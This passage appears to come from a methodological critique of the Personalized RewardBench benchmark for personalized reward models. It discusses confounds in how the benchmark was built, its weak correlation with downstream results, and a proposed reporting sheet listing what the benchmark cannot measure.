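With the list of key points, Gemini-3-Flash was right 98–99% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap of over 20 points to genuinely personal preferences, but a narrative can also contain ordinary facts. For example, someone who asks how to decline an invitation might mention in the narrative that the host is her boss. If a model makes a mistake because it lacks this fact about her situation, the mistake isn't evidence of whether it understands her tastes.

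General quality may also help models choose the preferred answer. For questions about society, human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness on average and the rejected ones 4.30, although the researchers describe both as high in quality and differing mainly in how well they meet the user's criteria. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of common function words, such as "the" and "of", also distinguished them with 61–65% accuracy. Reward models' accuracy barely changed when the researchers reworded every answer, so the models probably don't depend on wording, but they could still use the difference in helpfulness to choose.

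The tests with user histories are more informative about personalization. Adding the raw history to the input made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely needs, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. The researchers also trained five methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and adding user information raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. A control with another user's history would show how much of these gains depends on using the right person's history.

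The researchers also argue that the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used six reward models to select the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and the results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. PersonalRewardBench's correlations were lower, but the model with the lowest accuracy on the new benchmark came second in both tests. Six models are too few to establish a reliable relationship.

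### A short reporting sheet

A reporting sheet next to the score would help readers avoid these misunderstandings. It should state what the builders fixed, why they fixed it, what the data can't measure as a result, and which claim the score supports. For the main results of *Personalized RewardBench*, it could look like this:

| What was fixed | Why | What could not be measured |
|---|---|---|
| One question per user | The source data has one test question per user | Self-consistency, and whether a preference carries over to another question |
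| Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers | No reason stated; it keeps the writer the same within each pair | Preferences for other models' answers, and whether Gemini favours its own writing as a judge |
| One answer covers the key points and the other avoids them | To make the user's needs the main difference | Tastes in length, tone or refusals that the key points don't mention |
| Reward models don't see the user's history | Most haven't learned to use it | How well a model learns from a person's past |
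| The key points decide the correct answer | They give explicit criteria for each question | Whether the user would choose that answer |
| Three subject areas | The researchers consider personalization critical there | Performance on other uses, such as programming |

The score supports the claim that the best model tested, without a user's history, prefers the answer that covers the user's extracted needs in 72–76% of cases, depending on the subject. Showing that the model has learned a user's preferences would require several choices from the same user, a comparison with a single model for all users, and a test with another user's history.
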